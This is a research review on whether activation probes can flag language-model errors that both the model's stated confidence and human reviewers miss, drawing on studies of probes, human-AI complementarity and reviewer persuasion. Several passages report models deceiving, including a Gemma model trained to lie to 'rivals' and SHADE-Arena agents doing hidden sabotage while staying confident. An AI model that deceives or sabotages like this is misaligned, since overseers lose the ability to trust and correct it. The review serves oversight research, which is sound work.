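# Can a language model's activations reveal errors that its stated confidence and human reviewers both miss?

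## What does it mean for a model's activations and its stated confidence to disagree?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Some of what they write is false, and the false parts often read just like the true ones. For example, given the opening "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago", although Obama was born in Honolulu. The sentence contains no word such as "probably" to signal doubt, and a hurried reviewer who also associates Obama with Chicago could easily approve it.

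*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this completion as an illustration, not as the logged output of a particular model. The hurried reviewer is also invented. But the paper contains a real case of a similar oversight. It pairs the false sentence with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which it labels correct. Obama taught law in Chicago, but his degrees are from Columbia and Harvard. Even researchers writing about this kind of mistake apparently missed it because Obama is so strongly associated with the city.

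While a model writes "Chicago", it computes many numbers that the user never sees but researchers can record. If those numbers differ between true and false answers, a detector could pick out some errors that look correct to everyone and send them to an expert.

### What gets measured

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's **activations**, also called hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so the lists for one token contain about 131,000 numbers in total.

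A **probe** is a small classifier that takes such a list and returns a score. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a common and very simple kind, a logistic regression:

p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, they had a model solve 100 mathematics problems, recorded the activations at the last token of each solution, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was wrong. Training on these labels makes the probe a correctness probe, and it doesn't change the language model.

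**Stated confidence** is how sure the model says it is, in words or as a number, either in the answer or when someone asks afterwards. "I'm 95% sure" is high stated confidence, and so is answering "Chicago" without hedging.

**Token probability** is the probability that the model assigned to the words it produced. In a made-up example, just before writing "Chicago", the model assigns 0.7 to "Chicago", 0.2 to "Honolulu", and the remaining 0.1 across the rest of its vocabulary. The answer doesn't show the reader these probabilities. Token probability and stated confidence both describe the model's output, but they can differ a lot.

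To compare such signals, researchers mostly use **AUROC**, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong output a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Take five invented outputs:

| Output | Truth | Probe's error score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 0.9 | 95% |
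| B | wrong | 0.4 | 90% |
| C | right | 0.6 | 95% |
| D | right | 0.3 | 95% |
| E | right | 0.1 | 90% |

Two wrong outputs (A and B) and three right ones (C, D and E) make six wrong-right pairs. The probe's score ranks A as more suspicious than C, D and E, and B as more suspicious than D and E but less suspicious than C. Five of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, an AUROC of 0.83. If stated confidence is the detector instead, with lower confidence treated as more suspicious, A ties with C and D and ranks below E, while B ranks above C and D and ties with E. Counting each tie as half a point gives 3.5 out of 6, an AUROC of 0.58.

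AUROC can be calculated without a cut-off, but acting on a score requires one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe flags A and C. It therefore flags half of the wrong outputs (its detection rate) and one third of the right outputs (its false-alarm rate).

A high AUROC can mislead in at least two ways. First, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that when the test pools many questions, a probe can do well just by recognising the hard ones, in which case its score would carry little information about the particular answer. Second, a probe can detect an error in the text without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to tell the corrupted chains from clean ones. On open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters,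 the probes did this with an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher. When the same scores were used to predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, which is about chance.

### Two readings of one computation

Here, a model's activations and its stated confidence disagree when the model presents an answer as certain but a correctness probe gives that answer a high error score. These two measurements can conflict even if the model does not hold two opinions.

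Both readings come from the activations, because the model computes its words from them, including its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026) showed this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They identified the change in activations that goes with high stated confidence and added it while Llama-3.1-8B was rating its confidence on mathematics problems. The average rating rose from 45% to 86%. When they subtracted the change instead, the average fell to 18%.

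Miao and Ungar also fitted one probe to the model's accuracy and another to its stated confidence, and compared the two lists of weights. Treated as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions, the lists were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar report the same pattern in Llama and Mistral models of similar size, and conclude that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. That seems a bit strong, because two arrows drawn at random in so many dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The result does support the claim that the probe's estimate of accuracy can differ from the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't show whether the probe is right when they differ.

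A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, then later chose between giving their answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. On one of the question sets, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time, so its ratings could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is therefore an easy baseline for a probe to beat, and token probability is a fairer comparison.

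### Three verdicts on a wrong answer

Take an output that is in fact wrong. The model attaches high or low confidence to it, a reviewer approves or rejects it, and a probe flags it or lets it pass. That gives eight combinations, though several come to the same thing in practice if a low stated confidence already sends an output to an expert:

| Stated confidence | Reviewer | Probe | What happens to the wrong output |
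|---|---|---|---|
| high | approves | flags | gets through, unless the flag sends it to an expert |
| high | approves | passes | gets through |
| high | rejects | either | the reviewer stops it |
| low | approves | either | goes to an expert because of the low confidence |
| low | rejects | either | the reviewer stops it |

A **shared miss** is a wrong output that the model states with high confidence and a human reviewer approves. One example is the answer "Chicago", stated without hedging. A probe changes the outcome only for the shared misses it flags, so the outputs to watch are those that the model states confidently, the reviewer approves and the probe flags.

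Having an expert read everything is impractical mainly because it takes so long. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built on real work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Grading a single comparison between pieces of work took them over an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how review time limits the time a model can save. On the benchmark's public tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the job and 109 to review someone else's attempt. If an expert must review every draft, the work can go at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the model writes its drafts instantly. Experts are also fallible, and in GDPval they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

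Sending experts only the outputs on which the model says it is unsure would save their time, but the evidence for confidence-based rules like this is mixed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that in fact-checking, combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence beat using either alone. That result doesn't seem to be general. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried many ways of choosing between a human's and a model's answer by confidence, on eight datasets of safety-related judgements. Even the best rule in each set-up averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. The researchers also note that such rules may keep confidently wrong answers away from human review altogether.

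This weakness is older than chatbots. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, separate known unknowns, where a classifier errs with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, where it errs with high confidence. Their example is an image classifier that has only ever seen black dogs and white or brown cats. Shown a white dog, it answers "cat" and gives that answer a high score. Methods that look for low confidence will never bring up the white dog. (The confidence here is the classifier's own numerical score, which is closer to token probability than to anything a chatbot says about itself.)

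Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and it states 60 of those errors with high confidence. If only low-confidence outputs go to experts, the ordinary reviewer has to catch those 60. Any the reviewer approves, say 20, reach the user however good the experts are. A probe that flags 80 of the 100 errors could still miss exactly those 20. The probe's overall AUROC doesn't give the two rates needed to judge its value here: its detection rate among errors that were stated confidently and approved, and its false-alarm rate among correct answers that were just as confident and also approved.

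### Errors and lies

"Chicago" could also be a lie. Suppose an operator instructs the model to mislead users about Obama's early life. The model writes the same false sentence, but answers "Honolulu" when asked without that instruction. An **error** is a false answer that the model gives when nothing in its instructions or incentives encourages it to mislead. People call this an error in good faith, though the phrase applies only loosely to a program. The discussion from here on is about errors.

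The distinction between lies and ordinary errors matters because a probe trained on lies may detect the instruction to deceive, or the difference between the model's answer and the one it would otherwise have given. An ordinary error may involve neither. Applying a finding about lies to ordinary errors therefore requires some reason to expect the same signal when nothing pushed the model towards the falsehood.

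Some cases are hard to classify as error or deception. *Not One Belief* (2026), reviewing earlier probing work, mentions evidence that a model may encode the correct answer while it generates a wrong one. That still counts as an error if nothing pushed the model to mislead. Yuan and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that the model "conceals what it knows". Their evidence is that a probe on the activations after the first step of a solution predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79, while a simple classifier of the words in that step got 0.59. The activations therefore carried information that the word-based classifier could not find in the text. But nobody had asked the models to hide anything, and "conceals" suggests a motive that the experiment didn't look for.

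### Two expectations

Activations may give a partly independent view of an error. An answer is a few words and a confidence rating is a single number, while the activations that produce them contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, so some trace of a faulty computation could remain there without appearing in the text. Yuan and colleagues report the most striking evidence for this. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.953, against 0.674 for stated confidence and 0.676 for the probability the model assigned to its written solution. But the size of the effect varies a good deal. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.737 on new problems.

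Activations may reflect the same causes that made the error convincing. Both the model and the reviewer strongly associate Obama with Chicago. If that association produces the false answer in the way a real memory would produce a true one (Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination), a probe may find nothing unusual in the activations. Two other findings lend this some support. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that probe scores matched actual success rates on factual questions far more closely than stated confidence did, but that the probes did not detect answers the model gave consistently and wrongly. *Not One Belief* reports that, in the conversations it studied on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, whereas a truth detector's reading should depend on whether the answer is true.

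Both expectations could be right about different errors, since a slip in a calculation has little in common with a false belief about a president that many online sources seem to support. But they lead to different predictions about errors that both stated confidence and human reviewers miss. One could test them by computing the probe's AUROC only on outputs that the model stated with confidence and a reviewer approved. If the probe provides partly independent evidence, wrong outputs should still score clearly higher than right ones. If the misses have the same causes, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5. This figure can't be calculated from the two main experiments because neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues used human reviewers, and Cheang and colleagues also didn't measure stated confidence.

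## How often do models and human reviewers miss the same errors?

How common shared misses are depends on three numbers, all counted among wrong outputs only: p(A), the share that the model states with high confidence; p(B), the share that reviewers approve; and r, the correlation between the two. The correlation is 0 if they are unrelated, and positive if reviewers approve confident errors more often than hesitant ones. The share of errors that get past both is

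joint miss rate = p(A)p(B) + r × √( p(A)(1 − p(A)) p(B)(1 − p(B)) )

The first term is the joint miss rate if the model and reviewers miss errors independently, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For example, if the model were confident on 80% of its errors and reviewers approved 50% of them, the first term would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The square root would be 0.2, so a correlation of 0.3 would add 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percentage points, for a joint rate of 46%.

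With these rates, r (the joint rate) can't exceed 50%, because reviewers approve only half of the errors. It can't fall below 30%, because 80% and 50% add up to 130%, so the two groups of missed errors must overlap by at least 30%. Most of the shared misses in this example therefore come from the two high individual rates, and the correlation matters less.

None of the studies below measured p(A), p(B) and r on the same wrong outputs. Most measured how often people and models both get the same question wrong, which is related to how often reviewers approve a model's wrong answers but not the same. Reviewers may spot a flaw in the answer to a question they couldn't have answered themselves, or be persuaded by a wrong answer when they could have answered correctly on their own.

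### When people and models answer separately

The largest of these datasets comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The items ask, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or whether an assistant's last message is deceptive. Three raters answered each item without help from the study's models, and the most common answer counted as the human one. The raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Their results overlap like this (the right-right and wrong-wrong cells follow by subtraction):

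| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% of items rather than 22%. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.39, and Shi and colleagues report 0.41 between humans and models on their test items. The correlation between Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60. People were therefore more useful than Gemini for checking Sonnet's answers. Although they were less accurate overall, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

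Still, the raters were also wrong on 63% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model was wrong on about 31% of all items, but items that it got wrong and the lay raters got right made up only 8.9% of the total. The raters were therefore also wrong on roughly 70% of the model's errors. They were allowed to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the overlap could come from a second chatbot making the same mistake.

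The result seems to be different for images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether 136 lay participants and four multimodal models could tell real photographs of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food, from AI-generated versions. Human and model errors were largely uncorrelated, while the four models' errors correlated strongly with one another. The task was spotting fake images, so the result can't be used to estimate r for written answers.

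A low correlation between human and model errors doesn't make shared misses rare. On fakes from the hardest image generator, people caught 48.5% and the models caught 5.9% on average. Even if their errors on those fakes were independent, a person and a typical model would both accept about 48% of them (0.515 × 0.941). The models' confidence wouldn't have helped either, since for all four models, higher reported confidence went with lower accuracy.

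People and models can make the same errors even when they haven't seen each other's answers. The simplest reason is that some items are harder for everyone. Suppose half the items on a test are easy and half are hard. A person and a model each get 10% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones wrong, and within each half their errors are independent. Each is then wrong on 35% of the whole test. If their errors were also independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on about 12% of the items. Instead, both are wrong on 18.5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.27.

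*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes the same problem in software engineering. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same effect could explain part of the 0.41 above, because the datasets it covers differ widely in difficulty.

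Questions can be hard in at least two ways, though. A reviewer checking an answer to an obscure question about a film director may realize they don't know the answer, and look it up or pass the question on. A reviewer who associates Obama with Chicago has no reason to hesitate over a claim that he was born there. A study that compares answers would count both as shared errors, but the reviewer is much more likely to approve the model's error in the second case.

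### Why combining the judgements added so little

If people are right on some of the items that models get wrong, it should be possible to combine their answers and be more accurate than either alone. Xu and colleagues tried to do this using the confidence of both. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual questions, long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Three to five people also answered each item and rated their own confidence.

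Raw confidence ratings from a person and a model aren't comparable, so Xu and colleagues used part of the data to calibrate both, remapping the ratings so that a score of 70% would mean being right about 70% of the time. Then they tried several rules for choosing an answer. One rule took the human answer only if the model's confidence was below one threshold and the human's was above another. They dropped one source on which the model was almost always right, and tested the rules on 952 items they hadn't used for fitting.

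The model alone got 68.9% right, the human majority 49.9%, and the best rules 69.3%. The 0.4-point difference between the best rules and the model alone is about four items. Xu and colleagues put the study's power to detect an effect of this size at 5.4%, so the difference is hardly evidence of any gain.

Choosing perfectly which items to hand over could have added up to about 9 points, but the confidence ratings didn't identify those items. The problem was worst on three datasets where the task was to judge whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of computing the model's confidence on these, and all of them had an AUROC of about 0.5. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which AI agents sometimes carry out hidden sabotage, the model's confidence stayed high while its accuracy was only 59.4%. Calibration can lower all of the scores to match the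 accuracy, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

Combining human and model answers could have helped more in Shi and colleagues' study, because their raters were nearly as accurate as the models. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the raters or the model had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But the rules they tested for choosing between the two did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. With Gemini, one rule chose the model's answer every time and so missed all 418 corrections that the raters could have supplied. Another rule compared how consistently each side answered and gave ties to the model. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so this rule discarded 39 correct human answers.

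In those 39 cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and a person could have corrected it. They are close to the errors that matter here, though the measure is consistency, which can differ from stated confidence. Such errors are a reason to look for a signal outside the model's answers, and Xu and colleagues suggest future work on activation probes that detect confident errors. A first attempt by Shi and colleagues wasn't encouraging. They used a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to supply the model's confidence for the comparison. The resulting choices beat both the model and the raters on two of the seven datasets where the probe had usable scores, but the gains of 2.2 and 0.8 points were well within the statistical uncertainty.

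### When people see the model's answer first

So far the people and the models have answered separately. But reviewers read the model's output first, and this can change their judgement.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it gave with high confidence, and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the accuracy of raters with and without help:

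| Kind of help | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With Gemini's help, raters became more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of its errors. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right, about 63% of the total, which added about 7 points to their overall accuracy. On the other 37%, their accuracy fell by 14.4 points, which subtracted about 5. The share of items that both Gemini and the raters got wrong rose from about 23% to 29%, an increase that can't be seen from the raters' overall accuracy alone.

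Part of the reason is that when Sonnet's first choice was wrong, raters rarely picked a correct alternative. Of those who chose one of the listed candidates, only 11% picked the correct one on a lie-detection dataset, and 16% did on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered every smaller question in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly checking its work.

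In one item, Sonnet made a confident error that human raters then repeated. A user asked about eating disorders in their demographic group, and the assistant's reply presumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information about it. All three raters who worked alone chose the correct label for that reply, "deceptive". Sonnet gave 95% to "not deceptive" and listed the correct reading only as an unlikely alternative. Of the three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates, two chose the wrong one. They never saw the 95%, so the written rationale presumably persuaded them.

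These comparisons have weaknesses. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned raters to conditions at random, so the raters with help may have differed from those without it. Also, on two datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assisting models couldn't. But the drop on the model's errors is large and appears with both kinds of help.

Xu and colleagues found a milder effect. When raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain wasn't statistically significant. Raters adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61% of the cases where it was wrong, but the help didn't reduce the number of errors they corrected. The study tested this help only on the items where the model's confidence was lowest, so it provides little evidence about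 errors that the model states with confidence.

### Confident wording and long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how wording and length affect whether people believe a model's answer. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions across a wide range of token probabilities, so each model was right on only 50% to 63% of its questions.

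Participants tended to overestimate how often the answers were right when they read the models' default explanations. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of certainty with three lengths. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then looked at explanations whose wording matched the model's token probability, hesitant when it was low and confident when it was high. With these explanations, participants estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

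That remedy works only for errors with a low token probability. In the hardest cases, the model assigns a high probability to an error such as "Chicago", so wording matched to that probability will also be confident and won't warn the reader. The experiment still supports the idea that fluent, confident text raises p(B), the share of errors that reviewers approve.

The models are old by now. Most participants also knew little about the subjects, and experts might be harder to sway, though some newer evidence suggests that they are vulnerable too. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they received incorrect recommendations from a language model, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Confident wording may not have caused the drop, since a plain wrong recommendation might do the same.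 Training may also push models towards persuasive text. A later section describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more often right.

### Hard items or persuasion?

If reviewers miss the same error as the model because the item is hard, they need more knowledge or better tools. If they miss it because the model persuaded them, it may be enough to have them answer before they see the model's output.

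The figures from Shi and colleagues let us roughly separate the effect of the items themselves from the effect of seeing Sonnet's answers. Without help, raters were wrong on 37.5% of all items but on 63.3% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. They hadn't seen Sonnet's answers, so the difference must come from something about the items that affects both, such as their difficulty or a false belief they invite. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers were wrong on 79.4% of the items it got wrong. The additional 16 points are the best estimate available here of persuasion, though the groups of raters may have differed.

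Clinicians can also influence the model. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues. The model's output contained every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. If a hospital gives a model the doctor's notes, the model's agreement with the doctor is therefore only partly an independent second opinion.

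Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run a "paired-error audit" before they adopt a model, though they haven't run one themselves. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard. It sorts the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. Afterwards, the hospital repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model. The first round measures how often clinicians and the model err on the same cases when working separately, and the second shows what changes once clinicians see the model's output.

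In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on just 0.71% of cases, about half the actual rate. The correlation between the errors is only 0.10, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number that both miss. In the opening example, by contrast, a correlation of 0.3 raised the joint rate by less than a sixth.

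Auditing rare events also takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independence. But a model and reviewer whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

The same design could measure shared misses directly if it also recorded the model's stated confidence in each output and had the reviewer, after answering alone, read the output and approve or reject it. The sample would still need to be large. If 10% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 outputs contain about 100 errors, and the measured joint miss rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the 40% in the opening example from the 46%. With 20,000 outputs, the standard error falls to about 1 point, but someone would have to establish the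 right answer for all 20,000.

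## How is a signal of falsehood read from activations?

A probe learns whatever separates the examples with one label from the examples with another, so whether its score measures falsehood or something else depends on the examples and labels chosen to train it.

### Building a correctness probe

Suppose someone wants a correctness probe for a model that answers trivia questions. The usual procedure is:

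1. Have the model answer a few thousand questions.
2. Mark each answer against an answer key, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right.
3. Save the activation h at one layer and one token for each answer.
4. Fit the weights w and the constant b so that p = σ(w · h + b) is high for wrong answers and low for right ones.
5. Repeat this for other layers, and keep the layer that works best on answers left out of the fitting.
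6. Choose a cut-off above which the probe flags an answer.

The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). If an activation had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and fitting gave w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, then w · h + b would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the error score would be σ(0.8) = 0.69.

The computer finds w and b by adjusting them to lower the average penalty across answers. For an answer with score p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the answer is wrong and −ln(1 − p) if it is right. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so the scores that are furthest off influence the fit most.

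A linear probe can have more weights than training examples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained correctness probes on five open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,000 examples for short answers. One layer of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per token, and for their main comparisons they joined five neighbouring layers, which gives the probe 20,480 weights. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate its training answers perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, and judge the probe only on answers it wasn't fitted to.

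Each of the other steps also changes what the probe's score means.

Kossen and colleagues trained their probes on the model's most likely answer to each question. Such probes learn about the errors the model makes by default, in the format used for training. The short answers averaged about 15 characters and the long ones about 100, so even the long answers were much shorter than a typical legal memo or computer program.

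**The labels.** They scored short answers by word overlap with the answer key and had GPT-4 grade the longer ones. If the grader wrongly accepts "Chicago", the training data tells the probe that "Chicago" is fine. (A later section looks at labels from reviewers who make such mistakes.)

A probe can read the activation at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the answer, where the activation can also reflect what the model wrote. On short answers, Kossen and colleagues' correctness probes did about equally well at both positions. These probes may therefore largely be detecting whether the question is one the model tends to get wrong. This isn't certain, because the model always gave its most likely answer, which the activations at the end of the question may already have contained.

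The best layer to read differs between models. Kossen and colleagues' correctness probes used layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layers 31 to 35 of 80 in Llama-3-70B, but nearly the last layers in Llama-2-70B. A standard way to choose is cross-validation, which fits a probe on four fifths of the training answers, scores it on the remaining fifth, repeats this until each fifth has been scored, and averages the AUROC for each layer. Trying every layer on the test answers and reporting the best score gives a figure that is too high, because one of 32 layers is likely to score well partly by luck.

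For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the cut-off is the score that 10% of correct answers exceed, measured on answers not used in the fitting. An answer's score may not equal the chance that it is wrong. Suppose half of the training answers were wrong and the scores matched the error rates in training, but only 10% of answers are wrong in use. If nothing else has changed, an answer with a score of 0.5 now has a 10% chance of being wrong. The detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, but a much larger share of flags are false alarms.

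### What the labels can teach

Correctness is only one possible training target. Two others are common, and they need different labels:

| What the probe predicts | Where the labels come from | What it may learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answer is right | An answer key | Which topics and questions the model finds hard |
| Whether a given statement is true | Statements that people have already checked | Whether the statement is likely text, or widely believed |
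| How much repeated answers would vary | More answers from the same model | Which types of question allow only a few answers |

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement it reads is true. They gave Llama-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", so the falsehoods came from the researchers, not the models. To decide where to place the probes, they ran a model on the Chicago statement, replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and measured how far each replacement pushed the model towards labelling the statement "TRUE". One group of activations with a large effect was at the last word and the full stop, and they trained their probes on activations at the full stop.

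A probe like this could learn only which sentences are likely. Negated statements are a good test, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the likely ending is "France", which makes the sentence false. For statements about cities, the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation with its truth of 0.85 for ordinary statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of negated statements. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better in the larger models, so they were detecting more than likelihood.

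Still, the statements were all simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate what is true from what is "commonly believed". Detecting errors that stated confidence and human reviewers both miss depends on that distinction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can fail badly when two labels agree throughout its training data. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Jayabahu trained a probe to predict the secret bit using only ally conversations, where the bit always matches the answer the game calls for. He then tested it on rival conversations with a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals every time. The probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of examples with different secret bits in the wrong order,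 as a probe for the called-for answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

The game is about lying, so its numbers don't carry over to ordinary errors, but the problem with its labels does. Suppose a probe is trained on well-known facts about where people were born. In nearly every example, the true city is also the one most strongly associated with the person. The labels therefore fit a probe for truth and a probe for association equally well, even though the two would give opposite scores to "Barack Obama was born in Chicago". Telling them apart would require training data with many popular misconceptions, reliably labeled.

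*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may represent truth in a simple way because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling true text from false helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. The paper reports a similar pattern in pretrained models. If this explanation is right, a misconception that often appears in otherwise accurate texts could plausibly be represented as true, though the toy-model experiment doesn't test this.

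### Answers that vary

Another approach needs no answer key. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and check whether it keeps giving the same answer. They have to compare meanings, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. Kossen and colleagues used a second language model to group two answers together if each implied the other.

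**Semantic entropy** measures how widely the answers spread over these groups. In the count-based version that Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, set out, it is

SE = −Σ (c/N) × ln(c/N)

where N is the number of answers, c is the number in one group, and the sum runs over all groups. If ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings, the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, which gives about 1.03 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Other splits of ten answers give:

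| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All different | 2.30 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.33 |
| 9 wrong, 1 right | 0.33 |
| All "Honolulu" | 0 |
| All "Chicago" | 0 |

Semantic entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. A model that always answers "Chicago" gets the same score as one that always answers "Honolulu", so an error the model always repeats has zero semantic entropy. A small sample makes this a little worse. If the model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will repeat it in about 35% of cases (0.9^10), and the measured entropy will be 0 even though the model sometimes answers differently.

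This limit is well known. Ciosek and colleagues apply semantic entropy to "confabulatory" errors, in which the model makes up details at random. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these errors as a subset of hallucinations. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limit in SelfCheckGPT, which also compares repeated answers.

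Semantic entropy can still catch some errors that the model states with confidence. For example, a model might name a different city each time it answers the same question, while always saying that it is 95% sure. Among confident errors, the method misses only those that the model repeats.

### Predicting the variation from one answer

Sampling ten extra answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass. For each training question, they saved the activation for the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more answers, and calculated their semantic entropy. Each probe learned to predict whether that entropy was high or low.

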